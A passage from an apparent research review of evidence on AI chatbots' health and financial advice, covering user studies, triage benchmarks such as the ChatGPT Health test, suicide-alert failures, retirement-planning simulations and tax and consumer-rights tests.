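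The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 3 points higher in choosing care. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A developer who relied on simulated patients would therefore get too favourable a score and learn little about which illnesses users have trouble describing.

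### How far the result still applies

GPT-4o had been available for 21 months when the study appeared. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found the same gap between model release and publication in the median randomised trial of a medical language model. It attributes the gap mostly to researchers choosing old models, since 62% of the trials tested a family of models that its developer no longer updates. The Oxford team chose recent models, but 16 months passed between the last response, in October 2024, and publication.

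Models have improved greatly since then, and a better model should make fewer errors like the Australian telephone number. It is less clear how much a model's added knowledge helps when the user omits the decisive symptom, because the model still has to ask for it and the user still has to recognise the right answer and act on it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether people using them will do better.

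The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out symptoms they did not have. A real patient can feel where it hurts and has far more reason to get the answer right. But the participants had every relevant fact in writing and still left some out, while a real patient has to notice the facts first, perhaps while in pain. The artificial setting could have made chatbots look worse or better than they are in practice.

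The result also depends on the control group, whose members could search the web. Many used the NHS website, which offers free advice written for the public. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbots were no better than good online health information, which is a harder test than a comparison with no help at all. People who have no such website in their own language might gain more from a chatbot. The comparison would be less clear today because search engines now often place an AI summary above their results, so the control group would often see AI output too.

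Participants gave only a final answer, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind. Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, recorded people's decisions both before and after they used a tool. Accuracy barely changed with a language model, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a purpose-built symptom checker. This shows that software can improve lay people's decisions about their symptoms, but not that symptom checkers in general are better than chatbots, because the researchers had picked an app that performs well and many such apps are poor.

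### Chatbots that interview the user

The app probably succeeded in part because symptom checkers ask the questions, so users don't have to know which details matter. Doctors also ask the questions, and Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, cite estimates that taking a patient's history provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses.

A study by Google researchers tested whether a chatbot would do better if it led the conversation. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. Two worked through questions that medical students learn to ask, and the other two chose their own questions. The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one participants said a healthcare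 provider had given them.

Accuracy was about 28% higher on average for the four versions that interviewed users than for the one that let users lead, and all four did better than it. The versions with medical-school questions found the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the versions that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Asking questions apparently mattered more than which list of questions the chatbot used. In a separate check with 1,509 people from a general survey panel, accuracy was 72.6%, so the result does not seem to depend on the kind of person who owns a fitness tracker.

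Breda and colleagues also report that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the study did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary appointment. Only about 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, and some of them had been diagnosed before the chat, which may have shaped how they described their symptoms.

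The study's larger limitation for users is that it scored the chatbot's list, not what people did after reading it. In the Oxford experiment, more than half of GPT-4o's total loss came after the model had replied. An interview should reduce the loss that occurs when users describe the problem, but it may do nothing about the loss that occurs when they choose among five possible diagnoses and decide whether to call a doctor.

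Two other studies of chatbots that interview users leave the same question open. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that people with health questions of their own rated a chatbot that asked for background first as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, and did not mind waiting several turns for an answer. This removes the worry that people would give up on a chatbot that kept asking questions. But ratings don't measure accuracy, and the GPT-4o users in the Oxford study also liked a tool that had not helped them.

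*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, with patients who had urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, even though AMIE could not see medical records. Because these patients also had doctors on hand, the study supports using such a chatbot as a first step in a clinic but gives little guidance on what happens when someone at home has only the chatbot.

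Another approach is to train the user. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces to consult a chatbot with or without short lessons on how to use one. The lessons included videos of 30 seconds or less on topics such as how to start a conversation. People who took the lessons wrote and received more words (about 1,500 compared with 1,200), and evaluators who read the conversations rated them higher on awareness of their own health needs (2.95 compared with 2.34). The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 and over as for younger people, but smaller in the countryside than in cities. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial did not compare it with other sources of advice.

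The gap between model and user has therefore probably narrowed where the chatbot conducts an interview. Whether people now make better decisions is unknown, because none of these newer studies repeated the Oxford comparison with a current model and counted what users chose to do. A larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, may help answer this. According to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva page, 6,360 people judged one of 48 short invented cases, used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine, and then answered again. The trial finished in July 2025, according to its AI Analytics page, but neither registry page gives results.

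The study's exclusion rule could make the chatbot look better than it is when the results appear. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the chatbot group who finished in under six. The higher cutoff may simply reflect longer chatbot conversations, but it could also remove more of the hurried participants from that group.

### What happens in everyday use

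The chatbots people use every day still tend to give advice before they ask questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague complaint and a description a doctor could act on. In July 2026 they sent four scripted complaints to models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions.

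One script began with a sore leg that the patient thought might be a pulled muscle. All three models suggested treatments for a strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot. Later messages revealed that the patient had one swollen calf after a long journey and was using hormonal contraception, which made a clot more likely. In another script, the patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. None of the models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines, so the patient's diabetes and skipped insulin injection, a potentially fatal combination, did not come up at that point.

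Most of the first replies contained questions, but often alongside the advice. A sick person who reads two paragraphs about bland food may close the app before reaching a question about diabetes. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies opened with self-care advice. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines, so it improved the order of the conversation more reliably than its content. The study used four invented cases and no human users, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

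There is little evidence about what people do after a chatbot advises them on their symptoms. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, found that studies of chatbots and self-triage mostly asked people what they intended to do and seldom observed whether they followed the advice or sought care. In the experiments it covers, people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's.

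For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to weigh up decisions about their care, prepare for conversations with doctors, make sense of medical language and find emotional support, but rarely as a one-off source of diagnosis. Their use also changed as treatment went on. An experiment with a single decision wouldn't capture most of this. A patient who misunderstands a chatbot may correct the mistake at a later appointment, or may arrive already convinced of the wrong diagnosis, and a diary study of 25 people can't show which happens more often. The researchers had also told all the patients at the start that chatbots do not replace professional care, which may have made them more careful than most users.

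## How often do health chatbots give dangerous advice?

In tests using written descriptions of emergencies, widely used chatbots advised too little urgency in about 5% to 52% of cases, depending on the study. Much of that range comes from how each team chose its cases and scored the answers. The tests in this section have no human users, unlike the Oxford experiment, in which people consulted the chatbots. They measure how dangerous the advice would be if somebody followed it.

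### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, for a total of 60 test cases. Three doctors rated each case's urgency on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

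The team ran each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. This produced 960 answers. When a case had a single right level of urgency, ChatGPT Health chose it for 93% of the cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, but for only 48% of emergencies. In the other 52% of emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which was less urgent care than they needed.

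It also over-triaged 65% of the patients who only needed to stay at home, usually by suggesting a doctor's appointment and never by sending them to an emergency department. The rate was 34% when the vignette included measurements and 95% when it gave only symptoms. Few people at home have measurements such as a blood count, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

Comments from friends or family, which either played down the symptoms ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or raised a false alarm, changed the advice mainly in borderline cases. In those cases, 13.3% of answers moved to a different level of urgency when there was a comment, compared with 3.3% when there wasn't. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This is much larger than the fourfold rise in the raw shares because their statistical model compares each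 vignette with itself, and a few vignettes probably accounted for most of the shifts. Only 21 of the 40 shifts, with or without a comment, were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted, so the comments rarely made acceptable advice unacceptable.

### The suicide alerts

ChatGPT can show a banner that directs people to a suicide and crisis line. The Mount Sinai team tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 versions. For one patient who mentioned a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the scenario described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger he was in.

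Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables support a weaker claim, that the alerts were almost unrelated to risk. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients who had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 answers (20%) to patients who did not. That is still a serious fault in a safety feature. Even when the banner was missing, though, the advice was sometimes reasonable. The patient with the normal blood results was told every time to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the doctors had judged acceptable.

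The alerts matter because many people might need them. More than 1 million ChatGPT users a week send messages containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Medical Economics.

### Where the 52% comes from

The headline figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers to four vignettes, which describe only two patients. One has a worsening asthma attack and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors. In the version with measurements, the asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, had used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief, and had a raised carbon dioxide level, which can mean that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but then played them down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

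One of the journal's reviewers objected that four vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim, according to the *Peer Review File*. The team then tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. With these included, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 emergency answers, or 17%. Both this figure and the original 52% depend on which illnesses the researchers picked, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general. The same reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's race or insurance barely altered the answers, so the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests. The original 64 emergency answers are therefore closer to a sample of two patients than of 64.

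### The same cases in other formats

Under the Mount Sinai prompt, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these instructions mattered by giving the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in three formats. In the first, the models received the original prompt. In the second, they received each vignette rewritten as a patient might put it, with every fact kept, and answered freely. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted each free answer into one of the four levels. In the third, the models received the rewritten message but had to reply with a single letter.

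The table shows how many answers to the four emergency vignettes advised anything less than going to the emergency department now. It gives both counts where the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, free text | Six models, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 5 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
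| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 9 or 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **All four** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Much of the 50% comes from the scoring, although the figure appears to confirm the original result. In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to choose between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". They often chose the slower level because their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. When the models had to answer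 the same message by picking a lettered option, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

Most people who followed the free-text advice exactly would reach a doctor within hours. But a frightened person might remember only "be seen today" and book an appointment for late afternoon. The scale does not distinguish between these outcomes, and a test without users can't show which is more common. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also caution that each format produced a new answer, so some of the gap may be a real change in the advice.

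Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In another experiment in the same paper, with a different asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of their letter answers but in every free-text answer. A simple correction therefore can't convert a score from one format into a score from another.

The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it tested models directly instead of the product and ran each vignette only in its plainest variant, without comments from friends or obstacles to care. On the plain variants, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency in four, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues treat as the fair comparison with 17%. That figure makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because it recommended the emergency department in only one of 16 attempts at the symptoms-only asthma case, and that one happened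 to be the plain variant. When the researchers did run all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only cases on two models, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16 of 32 answers.

The remaining case is the asthma attack, which the models under-triaged in every format when given only the symptoms. The three Mount Sinai doctors called it an emergency, but the one doctor who audited the replication thought other views were also defensible. If the auditor is right, most of the errors behind the 52% were reasonable advice. Nearly every model tested dangerously underestimates the same emergency if the Mount Sinai doctors are right. A larger panel of emergency doctors could do more to settle this than further chatbot tests.

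### Would a conversation have gone better?

OpenAI also objected to the study's format. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. But Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that if the chatbot misses emergencies when it has clear and complete information, it is unlikely to do better with the patchy accounts that real users give.

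ChatGPT Health did no better on emergencies when it was given measurements as well as symptoms. It underestimated the urgency of 56% of emergencies with measurements and 47% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's reply is more persuasive for the symptoms-only cases, where a good question might have changed the answer, but it depends on the chatbot asking one.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 cases adapted from real medical consultations. Each case reveals the patient's situation in up to three stages, and each stage is labelled with the right action, which is sometimes to ask for more information before recommending anything. Only 19% of answers asked for more information when they should have. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. More often, the models told the patient to see a doctor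 before they knew enough to recommend it. They did better at the final stage, when they had all the facts, so chatbots would probably give better advice if they kept the conversation going.

In this test, "see a doctor today" counts as urgent care, which removes the scoring problem in the Mount Sinai scale. Even so, without the extra instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 16% of the cases that needed it, and the other general-purpose models failed in 6% to 45%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, failed in 86%. The two models with the fewest misses, at 6%, raised false alarms in 20% and 27% of the cases that were not urgent, while HuatuoGPT-o1 did so in 2%. Making a model more cautious can reduce missed urgent cases, but it also creates extra visits that somebody has to handle.

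The test showed the models all the patient's messages in one block, without the models' own earlier replies, so it did not reproduce a real conversation. A length limit may also have cut off some answers before they reached the main advice. Another benchmark, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used patients' questions about breathing problems and found similar rates. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than the patient needed 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, though each figure comes from only 50 answers.

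### What the answers leave out

Triage tests measure one decision, but medical advice can also harm people by recommending the wrong drug or leaving out a needed test. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this wider risk, built from 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that should not affect the advice.

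Doctors then rated 4,249 actions that someone might recommend in these cases, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors scored each action from 1 to 9, where 1 meant that doing it could cause severe harm and 9 meant that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated it that way. An AI grader compared each model's answer with the list of actions, and it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

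In the paper's 2026 revision, the systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Tools that search the medical literature before answering, which companies build mainly for doctors, had the lowest rates. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. This is partly because the grader was strict and often marked a step as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. But omissions are also the errors patients are least able to catch. A patient might question a surprising drug, but an answer that leaves out a vital blood test looks just as complete as one that includes it.

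The questions came from clinicians, so the percentages don't apply to consumers. As with the licensing-exam questions, a trained person had already picked out what matters. A doctor also reads the reply, and can notice a gap or order a missing test. Patients can do little of this, which suggests the same model would be more dangerous for them to use. But these were puzzling cases that a trained doctor could not resolve alone, and most consumer questions are surely easier. Wu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of real events, even for doctors.

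Every model did worse on the variants with irrelevant details, although the right advice had not changed. This result probably does apply to real patients, who often mention irrelevant details because they do not know which ones matter.

### Psychiatric emergencies

The lowest rate of missed emergencies comes from a test of mental health advice, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, first released April 2026). The test used 112 vignettes on problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. AI models wrote the vignettes, which a psychiatrist screened, and turned them into messages from the patient or a relative. The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency messages, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23 cases, they recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours.

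Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and they overstated the urgency of more than half of the routine cases. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate urgency the most. This only partly matches the trade-off in the breathing and general medical tests, because the model with the fewest misses in the breathing test also raised the fewest false alarms. A more capable model can reduce both kinds of error, while a more cautious one misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms.

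The chatbots gave no useful warning when they were wrong. When asked how confident they were, they answered "high" about 96% of the time, including in all 23 missed emergencies. Their explanations in those 23 cases often noted that the person was deteriorating badly but pointed to the absence of suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had similarly treated the absence of one classic danger sign as reassuring in the asthma patient's case.

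Format mattered less in this study than in the replication. When the researchers dropped the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots still recognised 96% of emergencies. A single sentence leaves little room for the conditional advice that confused the judges in the other study.

The 5.5% is still probably optimistic for ordinary use. The typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed to judge the danger, and few people in a crisis would supply that much. Two of the study's authors work for Microsoft and a third is a contractor there. Microsoft sells a competing health chatbot and paid for the doctors' ratings. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports worse results for depression in older people. ChatGPT under-triaged 10% of cases, Gemini 16% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, 22%. When a case needed a crisis response, ChatGPT gave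 a complete one in 12 of 30 answers and Doubao in 4 of 30.

### From wrong answers to harmed people

None of these tests measures how many people are harmed per million users. Estimating that from an error rate would also require knowing how many users have an emergency, how many act on the advice, and what they would have done otherwise.

An invented example shows how much depends on the last two. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about symptoms, and 1% of them describe a real emergency. At an error rate of 5.5%, 550 of those 10,000 people are told to seek care less urgently than they should, and at 52%, 5,200 are. If one in ten of them would otherwise have gone to hospital but now waits, the chatbot harms 55 people at the low rate and 520 at the high one. Everyone else with an emergency gets good advice. If one in ten of them would otherwise have stayed at home, the chatbot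 helps 945 people at the low rate and 480 at the high one. It therefore helps far more people than it harms at the low rate, but harms slightly more than it helps at the high one.

Doctors who defend these tools compare them with having no medical advice, or only a layperson's. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, said the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). That may well be true for people who cannot see a doctor, but for someone who would otherwise have called one, the relevant comparison is with the doctor's advice.

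Chatbot companies hold some of the missing data. Hua, Na and Ayubcha cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved someone's own symptoms or condition. Doctors could grade a random sample of such conversations for urgency and quality of advice, which would give an error rate for the questions people actually ask. To find out what happened next, researchers would need follow-up surveys or the medical records of users who consented. Hospitals could ask patients whether a chatbot had told them to wait, but would miss those who never came in. Lawsuits reveal individual cases, but not how many other people received the same advice without harm.

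The strongest evidence would come from a randomised trial run by a company. It would give some users a chatbot that asks about danger signs first and others the ordinary version, then compare how many in each group reached hospital too late. Because serious harm is rare, the trial would need a very large number of users, which the companies have but academic researchers do not. When the editors of *Nature Medicine* asked the Mount Sinai team for data on how people use ChatGPT Health, the team replied that none were available for its evaluation.

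## How good is AI advice about money, and do people follow it?

Chatbots give mostly sound general advice on saving and investing, and many people would be better prepared for retirement if they followed it. But chatbots often get tax rules, allowances and pension details wrong. People seem to follow the advice only in part. In a South Korean experiment with 400 employees, when two AI recommendations differed, participants' final choices differed by a little over a third as much.

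### A simulated lifetime of chatbot advice

It can take 40 years to find out whether a retirement plan was good, which is too long for an experiment, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues simulated those years in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and each of the two questions averaged 27. Only a third of the descriptions gave a dollar amount.

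The researchers then created 1,000 imaginary people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of each life, a program picks a message written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, replaces the figures with the imaginary person's own, and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turns the reply into dollar amounts. The program then draws that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and the next year starts from the new balances.

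In one example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 suggested building an emergency fund worth three to six months of essential spending, investing 15–25% of pay, and keeping a separate account for fun. The second model converted this advice into spending $44,378 over the year, adding $5,400 to safe savings and putting $12,445 into diversified share funds.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread money over a lifetime. In their version, a person makes the choices that give the highest expected value of this sum over all remaining years t, where c is spending:

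Σ βᵗ × cₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The number γ measures dislike of risk, and β measures how much next year's well-being counts compared with this year's. An extra dollar matters less to someone who is spending a lot, so the best plan keeps spending fairly steady. Under this plan, people save while they earn, keep a reserve for bad years and run their savings down in retirement. They also own shares, but fewer as they approach retirement, because they have fewer years of wages left to make up for a fall in the market.

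On these broad points the chatbot's advice was better than what respondents were doing. A third of respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Nearly all the simulated people came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds. On average they held about 65% of their wealth in shares, and this proportion fell after about age 45. Nearly all had more than $10,000 by age 30.

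Most of this improvement depends on following the advice every year. Following it once would raise the proportion of people who own any shares by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulation shows what savers would gain if they followed the advice for four decades, which few of them do.

### Where the advice goes wrong

GPT-5.2 recommended saving so much that the theory can explain it only with a β of 1.034, meaning that well-being next year counts for 3.4% more than well-being now. Over 40 years that compounds to almost a factor of four, so in the advice a person's comfort at 25 counts for about a quarter as much as their comfort at 65. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest as a possible defence that people usually fall short of savings targets, so a high target may bring them closer to the right amount.

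The advice after a job loss is harder to defend. When the simulated person's income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even when there was plenty in the reserve it had recommended building. It also relied on rules of thumb. Almost a third of its recommended savings rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of its recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings. It seldom suggested rebalancing, which means selling some of whatever has grown fastest to restore the intended mix of investments.

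The researchers fixed some of these problems with a detailed prompt that listed the person's circumstances and asked for professional lifetime planning. The implied β fell to 0.99 and spending dropped less after a job loss, but rebalancing did not improve. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, had much the same strengths and faults when they answered the ordinary messages.

### How the question changes the advice

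Ordinary users don't write to AI the way economists do, and what they write affects the advice they get. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation using messages from one group of people at a time, keeping pay and market returns the same.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Average wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Fewer shares |
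| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Fewer shares |

The researchers tested whether the model treats women differently or women ask for different things by adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. The model recommended a share of diversified stock funds 0.96 percentage points lower when a woman had written the message, whichever label it carried. The female label lowered the share by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the message. About a third of the combined gap therefore came from the model responding differently to otherwise identical messages. Labels for race had no detectable effect, though the model might still respond to subtler signs such as names or dialect.

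Advice that leads to lower wealth at 60 is not always worse. A woman who writes that she wants her money to be safe should get a safer portfolio, even if it grows more slowly. The effect of the gender label is more troubling, because gender alone is a weak predictor of how much risk she wants to take.

The answer also varies by chance. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). That is several times the effect of the gender label on a single answer, but unlike a bias, chance variation tends to even out over many answers.

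### Chatbots and human advisers

Chatbots recommend more shares than most people hold but usually fewer than professionals would. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 human advisers and nine language models chose portfolios for ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI set-ups chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. The advisers, however, projected their own taste for risk onto clients.

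The university's headline figure is that someone who invests £100,000 on AI advice could be up to £42,000 worse off after 20 years than with a human adviser. This compares the most cautious AI set-up, which would turn £100,000 into about £189,100, with the average human recommendation, which would produce £230,700. But an adviser's typical fee of 1% a year would cut the human figure to about £190,300 and the gap to £1,200. One GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the human recommendations overall, and some newer models took more risk than the advisers. For a wealthy saver, the fee may matter as much as whether the adviser is human.

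### Tests on tax, pensions and consumer rights

One wrong figure makes a tax return wrong, whereas saving 14% of one's pay instead of 15% makes little difference. Three American tests measured how well AI handles tax returns. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information they needed for simplified returns. *The New York Times* gave four chatbots invented cases from a tax company's training material, as The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) reports. The newest, *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, is closer to real life because the model gets some facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer for them.

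British tests cover a wider range of questions. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a September 2025 test in which the consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools about money, law, health and consumer rights. In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools on money alone.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *TaxCalcBench* | 51 simplified US tax returns | Models got less than a third right |
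| The Star | 8 invented US tax cases | Average error of more than $2,000 |
| DAPLab | 55 US tax returns with some facts held back | Best model got the final outcome wrong on 18% |
| Which? (2025) | 40 consumer questions | Overall marks of 55% to 71% |
| Which? (2026) | 15 money questions | Accuracy marks of 58% to 67% |

The tax results suggest rapid progress, but the tests differ too much to measure it. The best model in DAPLab's test failed on 36% of returns by the stricter standard of getting every checked field right, even with official guidance and tools for filling in the forms. The newspaper's chatbots did better when they received every figure sorted by tax document, but sorting the figures takes much of the knowledge that people hope the chatbot will supply.

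The Which? percentages are average marks for quality, so an accuracy mark of 58% does not mean that 42% of answers were wrong. The marks are also a poor guide to which tool is best, because Perplexity came top in 2025 and joint last in 2026, when the questions were different. Google fairly objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. Which? also sells money guidance, so it competes with the tools it tests.

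The 2025 testers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", but the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules. In 2026 Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred people looking for lost pensions to a service that had closed. When a question about travel insurance did not mention the UK, three tools gave answers suited to Americans.

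Wrong advice about consumer rights can weaken a person's position in a dispute. In the 2025 test, Copilot produced the false claim that passengers are due a full refund for any cancelled or delayed flight. Gemini's advice included withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. The tools did much better on tips for paying off debt, which were among the three highest-scoring topics in 2026, probably because the standard advice is simple and changes little.

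Smaller tests found similar weaknesses. For *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, NerdWallet put seven questions to three chatbots, which did well on questions with clear answers but gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) cites a university study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time, though one question isn't enough to estimate a general error rate.

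Access to official information does not by itself make AI advice reliable. The British government launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 to help people use its website. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (Tax Adviser, 2026) reports that a charity's testers found it helpful for directing people to the right page but doubted its accuracy. Website design can also contribute to errors. In a test by the consultancy Quietroom, an OpenAI agent could not read text inside expandable sections of pension sites and gave a wrong answer about when a member could retire, according to *AI-powered search tools struggle with pension content but most trust answers* (Abdi, 2026).

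### How much of the advice people follow

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a South Korean experiment in which 400 employees aged 35 to 55 divided an imaginary pension among 11 investment products. All of them had real workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. After making their choices, they saw one of two AI recommendations, assigned at random, and could revise their portfolios. The aggressive recommendation put 60% in high-risk products, and the cautious one put 20%. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of the reasoning. A bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20) depended on how the chosen portfolio performed in a simulation.

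After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. To measure the overall effect, the researchers calculated the pass-through, which is the share of the difference between the two recommendations that shows up in people's final portfolios:

pass-through = difference between the groups' final portfolios / difference between the recommendations

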